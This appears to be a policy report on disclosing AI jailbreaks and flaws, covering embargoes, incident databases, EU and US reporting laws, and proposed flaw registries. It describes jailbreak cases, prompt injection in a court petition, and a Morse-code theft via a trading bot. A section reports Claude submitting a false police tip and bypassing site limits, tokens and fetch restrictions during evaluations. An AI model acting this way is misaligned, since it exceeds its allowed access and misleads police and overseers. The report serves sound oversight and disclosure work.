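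Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, two leaders of the AI Security Incident Response Team, presented its first lessons in 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, they concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities and occur throughout a system. They also concluded that existing security processes are mature enough to adapt. But they found that the complexity of AI systems makes reports harder to sort and diagnose, and that tools for finding the flaws weren't good enough yet. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change.

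Their first conclusion fits application flaws better than jailbreaks. In *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, CERT/CC is less sure that the old process carries over. In conversations with AI developers and researchers, it found that it wasn't always clear what policy they expected or what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean.

CERT/CC also finds that disclosure often surprises suppliers who are new to it. Its staff repeat decades-old arguments with these suppliers and compare their reactions to the stages of grief. Many AI companies are at an early stage. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found an acceptance rate of only 27% for jailbreak reports. It classed 16% of suppliers as proactive, meaning they state which AI problems they accept. Another 44% did not mention AI, and 39% either dismissed AI reports or had no way to receive them.

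By July 2026, McIlvenny was more concerned about missing reports. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she said that many AI flaws had probably gone unreported, and that people who do report one often tell only one supplier. They are "not looking across all the vendors", she said, so nobody checks whether other products have the same weakness.

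Part of the reason is that AI researchers don't know the coordinators exist. In 2021, CERT staff pointed out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that there was no clear line of communication between people who study flaws in machine learning and people who run the systems. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers knew even less about CERT, CISA and MITRE than about OpenAI's and Anthropic's own channels. Researchers who find CERT/CC have to fill in 13 required fields, compared with four for OpenAI's bug bounty. However, CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports and covers any supplier's systems.

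CERT/CC hopes to get more reports through FLARE-AI, the shared form that Longpre and colleagues built. McIlvenny said CERT/CC could then check flaws across platforms and issue both CVE IDs and vulnerability notes. That would go further than the April 2025 note, but she gave no example of a jailbreak with a CVE ID. Staff will still review each report before deciding whether to coordinate it.

McIlvenny also did not give a yearly number of AI cases. Counting CERT/CC's published notes would give too low a figure because they leave out cases still under embargo and reports that CERT/CC declined. Without the yearly number, nobody outside CERT/CC can tell how close the team is to its limit.

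### Why an embargo suits a jailbreak badly

Suppliers can end an embargo on the library bug and publish once their patches are ready. With a jailbreak, they may never agree that a fix is ready. Cattell and colleagues note that remedies for a model can include retraining it, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose, and that models have no sharp line between an exploited state and a normal one.

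The companies could instead agree in advance on how low an attack's success rate must be for the flaw to count as fixed. If the limit were 1%, each company would need to see 299 attempts fail in a row to be 95% confident that its rate was below the limit, or 2,392 tests across eight companies. Computers can run these tests quickly, but the companies would also have to agree on what counts as a successful attack and let someone check the results.

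How long a fix takes is disputed. AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They contrast this with Google's view that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Anthropic's response to the Amazon jailbreak supports the researchers' view, because within three weeks of the government's order the company had a classifier that blocked over 99% of attempts. But the classifier addresses one technique, and Google may be referring to the underlying weakness.

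Models with public weights are harder to protect. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral have all released models that anyone can download, and they cannot recall the copies. An embargo that lasts until all those copies are safe will never end, but if it ends after 45 days, anyone can use the published details against the old copies.

Makers of internet-connected devices have long had a similar problem, because some of their products can be fixed only by physically replacing them. They can publish advice on limiting the damage, such as keeping the device off the open internet, and this works because the device's owner wants to be safe. A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers might likewise add a filter, but someone who downloaded the model to get a poison recipe won't add one.

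One compromise is to disclose that a jailbreak exists and which models it affects, but keep the exact prompt private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest something similar for bounty programmes. Finders would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period. Withholding the prompt would make the claim harder for other researchers to check, and a capable attacker might still work out the prompt from the description.

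Every added party also makes a leak more likely, as does every extension of the embargo, according to CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure*. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of leaking in any week, independently of the others. Over seven weeks, roughly the time between the first notifications and the April 2025 note, one company would have a 7% chance of leaking. With eight companies, the chance of at least one leak would be 43%. A jailbreak may be only a paragraph of text, which anyone who sees it can use immediately. Other people may also find it on their own during the embargo.

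CERT/CC advises finders and suppliers to consider a shorter embargo when a case has many participants. It adds that nobody has to wait indefinitely for a supplier that is making no progress. AI developers will often want a longer embargo because they need time to retrain and test.

Competition gives developers further reasons to disagree about when to publish. Rival software companies have cooperated on disclosure for decades, but a patch for a memory bug rarely makes a product less useful. A new jailbreak filter may also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's did, so a developer might prefer to wait until its rivals have added one too. A developer whose model resists the jailbreak gains from early publication.

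Non-disclosure agreements may prevent some finders from starting a multi-party case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties let participants warn a second developer. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has no non-disclosure agreement and explicitly lets finders report the same jailbreak to other companies.

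Other developers may not answer at all. Barton-Cooper sent xAI, the developer of Grok, a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given clear guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from creating a record that they knew about a danger, though understaffing could also explain why no one replied.

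A short embargo with a fixed end date would probably suit jailbreaks better than one that lasts until every developer has a fix. The coordinator could lengthen it for a jailbreak that gives real help with a weapon and skip it for one that is already on social media.

### Developers telling each other directly

A developer that learns of a jailbreak could warn its competitors directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement among its member companies to share such information.

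Warning other developers' safeguards teams directly could be much faster than going through a coordinator. Those teams can run the prompt on their own models the same day and don't have to agree on a public statement. Direct warnings also keep information about weapons within a small group.

The agreement's weakness is that outsiders can't tell how much the companies use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to share jailbreak data and defence methods routinely, and to publish how much they share. They also report that developers tend to dispute the severity of findings, so a company might decide that a jailbreak of its own model isn't serious enough to pass on.

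The agreement also covers only Forum members. Of the companies behind the eight chatbots in the 2025 note, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were members at the time, while DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI were not. A warning shared only among members would also not reach a hospital that uses one of the models, or a company that has built a product on a downloaded copy. Direct sharing could give developers a head start, but somebody else would still have to warn everyone outside the group.

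### National and European arrangements

Governments have set up several cybersecurity channels that could carry a warning to many companies. For most of them, it is unclear whether a jailbreak qualifies if nobody has stolen data or broken into a system.

In January 2025, CISA published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which describes how companies can voluntarily share information about security incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. The playbook easily covers an attack like EchoLeak, but probably not a model giving out a poison recipe, unless someone treats the failure of the safeguards as a security problem in itself. The CISA form that Longpre and colleagues examined covers security incidents in any system and has 18 to 20 required fields. CISA coordinates these reports with other organisations but does not publish them.

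The newest American scheme is Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse that uses AI to help coordinate the response to vulnerabilities. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts considered the government's promises for it overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch or mitigate first. That would be useful for handling the many flaws found by AI, but it suggests that the scheme is meant for ordinary software. Carnegie Mellon hopes that FLARE-AI and CERT/CC can supply reports to a federal AI clearinghouse, which might eventually bring in some model flaws.

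CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands have also issued guidance on running disclosure programmes. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, the guidance is for software manufacturers and online service providers, and covers sorting reports, fixing flaws and assigning CVE IDs. A chatbot company is an online service provider, so it could follow this advice for jailbreaks, but it is not obliged to count them as vulnerabilities.

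The NIS 2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, gives national response teams a role in coordinating disclosure. CIRCL's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) Policy* describes how this works in Luxembourg. People report a vulnerability through CIRCL's website and can ask to remain anonymous. CIRCL helps them deal with the supplier. The directive also led to the European Vulnerability Database, which the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA opened in 2025.

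NIS 2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that a "cyber threat" can exploit. EU law defines cyber threats broadly, mentioning harm to users and "other persons". A finder could cite those words to argue that a jailbreak for poison recipes is a vulnerability, but a response team could reply that the law is about protecting computer systems.

From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to warn a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a "corrective or mitigating measure" becoming available. This wording suits AI models well, because a filter that blocks most attempts to exploit a flaw could count as mitigation.

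Other parts of the law fit less well. It covers products, including the remote computing they need to work, so a chatbot's phone app is easier to bring under it than a website. Exploitation counts only if someone attacks a system without its owner's permission. A person who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot arguably does that, but a person who jailbreaks a downloaded model on their own computer does not. The duty might therefore cover misuse of a hosted model but not the same misuse of an open one. The EU AI Act has separate duties for serious incidents.

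| Arrangement | What it handles | Is a jailbreak in scope if nobody steals data? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's vulnerability notes | Vulnerabilities in any supplier's products | Yes, as the 2025 notes show |
| CISA's AI playbook | Voluntary sharing about AI security | Probably not |
| Gold Eagle | Coordinating and prioritising responses to vulnerabilities | Apparently not |
| CIRCL's disclosure process | Vulnerabilities reported under NIS 2 | Unclear |
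| European Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities in digital products and services | Unclear |
| Cyber Resilience Act reporting | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in products | Unclear for hosted models, unlikely for downloaded ones |

European response teams have urgent work on flaws in ordinary software. CERT-EU, which serves the EU's own institutions, describes attackers using AI to find such flaws in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. It cites a Google estimate that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a flaw's disclosure. Some European officials are also thinking about flaws in AI models. A specialist at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security co-wrote *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on the growing gap between established disclosure practice and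 AI security.

Even a well-run national channel would cover only some of the companies. The eight chatbots in the 2025 note came from American, Chinese and French companies. A report from Mistral to the French authorities under the Cyber Resilience Act could reach other European response teams and ENISA, but the Act does not require Mistral to tell OpenAI or DeepSeek. CERT/CC could not make the companies answer either, and its list still shows "unknown" for six of the seven suppliers.

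## AI incident databases and mandatory incident reports

If someone uses the recipe from the chemist prompt to poison a neighbour, the jailbreak has led to an incident. Several public databases collect such incidents, mostly from press reports. The EU and California also require AI companies to report the most serious incidents to government, and New York will do so from January 2027.

### How the main trackers work

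The best-known tracker with human editors is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which covers harms and near harms. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs it, according to the database's *Contact and Follow* page. Anyone can submit a report to the editors' queue, anonymously if they prefer. The editors review entries using public sources, according to Our World in Data's notes on the AIID's figures.

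Each incident number in the AI Incident Database stands for one event. Editors can file later articles about the event under the same number, so repeated coverage doesn't raise the count. On 19 September 2026, the newest incident on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1697 and the newest article was number 7977, which is nearly five articles per incident if the editors have retired few numbers.

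The AIID is growing faster than it was at the start of the year, though the numbers are small. The AIID's Daniel Atherton counted 148 new incidents from May to July (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026), up from 109 in the previous three months. Another 79 followed in the seven weeks to 19 September, which keeps the rate at about 1.6 a day. In November, the CVE Program published as many records every three days as the AIID has collected since it began. At 1.6 a day, the 8,648 successful attacks from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied would take almost 15 years to enter.

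Very few people seem to do much of the editorial work. Atherton writes the roundups and describes personally searching for missing incidents. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), published in January after eight years of incident collection, is the first in a series of posts on the database's funding needs.

The AIID does not report a backlog the way NIST does, but it often adds incidents long after they happen. Only 41 of the first 122 incidents in the summer batch are dated between May and July 2026, and one is a wrongful arrest from June 2021.

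The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software for the same job. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), still in beta, takes data from the news service Event Registry and treats several articles about one event as one incident. It lists about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than eleven times the AIID's total. Part of the difference comes from AIM's wider scope, since a hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident. AIM also lists legal disputes. One of its newest entries, from 2 December, is a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over the use of its product database for training.

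Anyone can submit a report to the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository through a ten-field form, and the project publishes entries under its own classification of harms. Longpre and colleagues found that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID passes reports on to other organisations, so a developer that doesn't read the databases may never learn of an entry about its model.

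MITRE has an AI incident sharing scheme connected to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The scheme's form has 53 fields, the most of the 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues compared. They found that MITRE shares reports with other organisations but doesn't disclose them publicly. Companies may be more willing to describe an embarrassing attack in confidence, but outsiders can't count the reports or check whether two of them concern the same flaw.

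### Incidents and flaws are different units

The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists events rather than the weaknesses that CVE Records describe. One weakness can cause many events or none, so the two kinds of list can't be added together or used to check each other.

Incident 1556 shows how a model flaw can get into the AI Incident Database (AIID). In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. If a researcher had found the trick first and privately told the bot's operator, there would have been no theft for a newspaper to cover and probably no AIID entry. A coordinator like CERT/CC would have been the place to report the flaw.

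The boundary is less strict for near harms. Incident 1497 concerns a petition to a Brazilian labour court that contained hidden instructions, apparently intended to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. The AIID recorded the attempt, although the incident's title doesn't claim that it worked. The submission forms of the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD also accept hazards and vulnerabilities, according to Longpre and colleagues. A finder could therefore submit the chemist prompt before anyone used it to hurt someone. But an editor who relies on public sources could add it only if there were something public to cite, and software that scans the news would find it only if a news story covered it.

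Few flaws found by testers meet that condition. Participants in Gray Swan's November contest broke models 157,308 times in 12 days. Breaking a model in a contest is not in itself an incident, and newspapers would cover only an unusual case.

Many incidents have little to do with model flaws. About half of the incidents in the AIID's data involve systems that generate video, voice or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Scams and impersonation were the largest group in the AIID's summer batch, with 27 of the 148 incidents. Someone who clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom is usually using a product that works as intended. Atherton put only 11 incidents under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and some of those were ordinary crimes committed with help from AI.

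The MIT researchers found that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused deliberately has risen. The falling share doesn't show that models have become harder to break, because a surge of deepfake scams would lower it even if there were as many technical failures as before.

### What the trackers miss

The count also depends on where the editors look. About 15 incidents in the summer batch, a tenth of the total, come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election and then searched back through the local press. Foreign media had largely ignored these cases. In the spring, similar searches of Balkan and south-east European media had found many incidents that the database had missed. Atherton warns that such clusters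 don't measure how often harm occurs in a country or involves a particular company.

A similar search in another country might well find as many. Nobody knows how many incidents remain in local newspapers that no AIID editor has read, so the true total could be several times the AIID's. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan far more news, but it still depends on press coverage. The OECD reports that media coverage of incidents has grown but has fallen as a share of all AI news. Either trend could reflect what news editors choose to print.

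The specialist tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* gives some idea of how thin the evidence is. It listed 289 cyberattacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026 in which attackers used or probably used AI. Two or more independent publishers had covered only 57 of them, and 31 were known only through an incident database. The databases therefore preserve cases that would otherwise be hard to find, but a registry that required two independent sources would exclude about four fifths of this list.

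The same tracker names the AI model in 119 of the 289 cases, or 41%. In the other 170, a developer reading the entry could not tell whether its own model was involved. The site's compilers count 177 attacks for 2026 so far, compared with 80 in all of 2025. They point out that these are counts of published reports, which leave out any attack that nobody wrote up.

Two editors reading the same article may classify it differently. If a chatbot encouraged a man's delusions, they might label it unsafe, badly designed or misused, and the label changes which trend the case supports. Atherton presents the groups in the AIID's roundups as editorial choices, and the editors sometimes revise the titles of old entries.

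The MIT AI Risk Repository uses language models to classify AIID incidents under five schemes, which it hopes will make classification more consistent. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with two expert reviewers who had read the reports independently. The comparison is useful, but two reviewers give only a rough measure of how much experts disagree. Consistent labels also can't supply facts missing from the original article, such as the model version.

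### Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case," and the model claimed to recall seeing a person who matched the description near the street named on the case's page.

Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms. The model then filled in a form on a real police website as if the task were an exercise.

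The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Without Anthropic's message, the police would probably never have known that an AI model sent the tip.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October along with others in which Claude had taken unintended actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

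- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact on the outside world. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case for the same reason. But an incident database needs a name, a date and a place to distinguish one event from another, and the police department supplied these in the Philadelphia case.

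No public tracker could have included the case before October. The press coverage then gave both the AIID's editors and the OECD's software enough information to create an entry. An AIID entry would give the event's date as 18 July, but its incident number would be assigned in October or later, so a monthly count based on incident numbers would not place it in July. An editor could list Anthropic as the developer and the police as the affected party. AIAAIC could record the same public facts. In MITRE's scheme, a participant would have to submit the case, and outsiders would not see it.

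ABC News and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) both identify the model that failed as Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more specific than usual. Of the titles of the first 122 incidents in the AIID's summer batch, ten mention ChatGPT, which has run on many models, and only one names a particular language model, GPT-4o. The OECD's search page has filters for the industry, the type of harm and the system's degree of autonomy, but none for the model or its version. Finding every incident involving Haiku 4.5 would therefore require a keyword search, which could miss articles that don't use the full name.

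It is much harder to establish whether Anthropic has fixed the flaw. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This stops the same test from reaching another police website, but it doesn't change the model. Fortune reports that Anthropic also said it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. A company that already uses Haiku 4.5 to fill in web forms can't tell from these statements whether its copy behaves differently now, or how often the model submits a form it shouldn't. A CVE Record would at least have a place to list a fixed version, though in this case that place might stay empty.

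Press-based trackers increasingly depend on companies to announce their own failures. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that OpenAI introduced the framework in September and used it to disclose six incidents. A month later, it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

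These disclosures are valuable because only the companies have the logs. They also distort any comparison between developers. Anthropic and OpenAI now have more recorded incidents partly because they looked for them and published the results, whereas a company that never checks its logs may have none.

### Legal duties to report

Governments can require reports that companies would not publish voluntarily. The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, and California and New York have written their own.

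| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure failures | National market surveillance authorities | Originally 2 August 2026; most high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025, with EU enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
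| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or policing, to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have ten days to report a death and two days to report an infrastructure disruption. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main requirements for high-risk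 systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 will probably produce few reports.

The duty on general-purpose models is more relevant to chatbots. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, which includes the leading models. Developers of models with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, which the public databases often lack. A voluntary code of practice, which many of the leading developers have signed, adds reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

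*EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first enforcement requests under the Act in October 2026, over security breaches by their AI agents. Both companies had already described such breaches in public. The requests may bring out details that the companies omitted, but the Act does not require the AI Office to publish the answers.

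SB 53 sets a higher threshold. It recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- death or injury because someone stole, altered or gained access to a model's weights
- death or injury because the developer lost control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

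Only the last of these can occur before any harm is done, and it is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring a report of a model flaw itself. It might apply to an agent that hid its activity from its developer during an ordinary task, but it doesn't apply when a user tricks a chatbot, because the model isn't deceiving its developer in that case.

New York's lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 closely but kept its much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. That is little time to reproduce a failure that occurs once in a hundred tries, so early reports may describe what happened without identifying the cause.

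The false tip Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would probably not have triggered any of these duties, because nobody was hurt and the police lost no time on it. If such an error had been reportable under SB 53, Anthropic would still have met the 15-day deadline, which starts when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, but 81 days after Claude had sent it. A legal deadline does little to speed up discovery, which took 72 of those 81 days.

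A single death from a poisoning planned with the chemist prompt could count as a serious incident in the EU if the model's answer contributed to it and the developer learned of the connection. The same death would fall far short of California's threshold of 50 victims. Before a poisoning, none of the three laws would require a developer to report the prompt, even if the prompt worked on all eight chatbots.

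The public can't yet see how many reports companies have filed. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services is required to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. New York's new office will also issue annual reports. An anonymised summary could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but a hospital choosing a chatbot could not use it to find out which model had failed.

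## Proposals for AI flaw registries and a shared report form

Since 2024, AI researchers have proposed ways to collect reports of flaws like the chemist prompt before they lead to an incident. Some want a list of model flaws similar to CVE, and one group has built a form meant to send a single report to many organisations.

### A list based on what developers promise

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure and a matching list, Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE). Each developer would write the standard for its own model, and a flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The CVE Program, by contrast, applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

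Developers would state a model's intent and scope in a model card, a document that describes what the model is for and how well it works. The intent is a mission statement with measurable targets. For a malware detector, a target might be to miss no more than 10% of malicious files. The scope mainly excludes known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. A company that releases a language model without any protections could declare prompt injections out of scope.

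The chemist prompt would therefore be a flaw in a model whose developer had promised that it would refuse questions about poisons, but not in an unprotected model. Nobody would have to decide whether a poison recipe has a security impact, the question that makes it so uncertain whether the prompt would get a CVE ID. A card can also cover a whole system. If a model sometimes produces hate speech and a separate filter is supposed to block it, hate speech that reaches the user is a flaw in the system, even though the model's own card allows for it.

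An obvious weakness is that a developer can keep problems from counting as flaws by promising little. Cattell and colleagues point out that Meta's model card for Llama 2 was extensive, while the card for Mistral's base model was too sparse for their process. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a purpose into scope once enough people used the model for it, even if the developer had never mentioned it. They do not set the threshold, and for a hosted model only the developer has the usage data needed to apply it.

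A report would go through up to three stages:

1. The finder submits one or more inputs, the outputs that the model should not have given, and an explanation of how they contradict the card.
2. The developer checks that the samples support the claim and that the behaviour is in scope and contrary to the stated intent. It can ask for more data.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the developer.

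The second stage could cause many disputes, because a developer may reject a report on statistical grounds. Suppose a developer states that its model answers no more than 1% of requests for poison recipes, and a finder's prompt works 4 times in 120. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail at least that often only about 3% of the time, so the finder seems to have good evidence. But the developer could reply that the finder picked an unusually effective prompt and that the average over ordinary requests is below 1%. The same objection applies to every jailbreak, so the card would have to say whether the 1% applies to ordinary users or to people trying to break the model.

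Cattell and colleagues also want automatic tests, which have no equivalent in a CVE Record. The system would store the samples from an accepted report and rerun them periodically, since a fix in one version of a model may not last into the next.

A trial at DEF CON 32, a hacker conference held in 2024, had model cards, a dedicated platform for reports and a panel for disputes. Hundreds of people took part, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Longpre and colleagues consider the trial proof that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. However, a single event with a prepared set-up is much easier to run than a permanent service for every model.

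The CFE list doesn't seem to have become a working registry. It is not among the 12 prominent reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues later surveyed. Other parts of the idea appear in later work. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed standardised flaw reports and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass them to everyone affected. Ghosh, one of the three people who proposed the CFE list, later helped build FLARE-AI, which has a standard report and a way to route it but no panel to settle disputes.

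### The AI Vulnerability Database and a wider CVE list

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is the closest equivalent to a CVE list for models. Anyone can submit a case about any company's system, and AVID sorts cases under security, ethics and performance. It could therefore list a biased hiring model as well as a jailbreak, whereas a CVE Numbering Authority would have to find a security impact in the hiring model before assigning it a CVE ID.

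AVID's form has 13 to 19 fields, six of them required, and its records can include the affected model and the flaw's severity, prevalence and reproducibility. AVID is meant for public disclosure, and a survey by Longpre and colleagues found that it had no process for coordinating with the affected companies. Cattell and colleagues made the same criticism in 2024 and added that developers had no way to rebut an entry. AVID can therefore publish a flaw that a CVE Numbering Authority would refuse, but someone else has to warn the developers.

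Palo Alto Networks would rather widen the CVE list than depend on a separate one. It argues that the CVE list leaves out malicious components, such as poisoned datasets and models with hidden backdoors, and that companies will adopt new standards fastest through infrastructure they already use. The second point is a strong practical argument, since the hospital's scanner already reads CVE data and would need new software to read anything else.

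The proposal deals with the easier cases, poisoned datasets and backdoored models. Users can replace these files, and the existing CVE rules may already cover some backdoored models. Palo Alto Networks does not specify new fields for a record. For a jailbreak, the most useful addition would be the success rate on each model. Without it, a wider CVE list could include the chemist prompt, but customers still couldn't tell which models answer it most often.

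### The planned AI information-sharing centre

The US government called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. ISACs are organisations through which companies in one sector, such as banking or energy, warn each other about threats. The AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would probably help agencies alert businesses to attacks and to vulnerabilities in AI models.

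By February 2026, the centre still had no launch date. Nick Andersen of CISA said a draft memo on how to set it up was circulating among agencies and that they were considering several options. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes him calling the work an "ongoing policy dialogue". He wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel it had to create a parallel group later.

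Some of the industry would prefer to use existing sharing centres. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argues for this in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. In either arrangement, companies would decide for themselves what to share. CNAS (2026) notes that the administration's approach relies heavily on voluntary cooperation under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information.

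The government has moved faster on software flaws that AI finds. On 14 July 2026 it announced Gold Eagle, a vulnerability clearinghouse that was already operating. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Its legal basis is an executive order from the month before, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. AI developers and operators of essential services use it to share vulnerabilities found in their software and avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

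It is unclear whether Gold Eagle makes the AI-ISAC less likely. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that the White House had not explained how the clearinghouse would work with existing sharing organisations or how private companies would join. CISA's role is also uncertain. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reports that the agency was helping to plan the AI-ISAC but was missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force.

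### Twelve ways to report a flaw

FLARE-AI, released as a demo on 1 July 2026, is a free online form for reporting any flaw in any general-purpose AI system. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. The experts included nine people from AI developers, 14 academic researchers and four from coordination bodies such as CERT/CC.

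| Reporting system | Required fields | Anonymous reports? | Process for sharing with other organisations? | Route to public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 8–9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, content form | 6–9 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, bug bounty form | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | No | Yes | No |
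| AVID | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, while eight have some process for coordinating with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness.

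Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several models must fill in at least 30 required fields across different forms to report it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Many of these fields cover the same facts in different words. Zhu and colleagues estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

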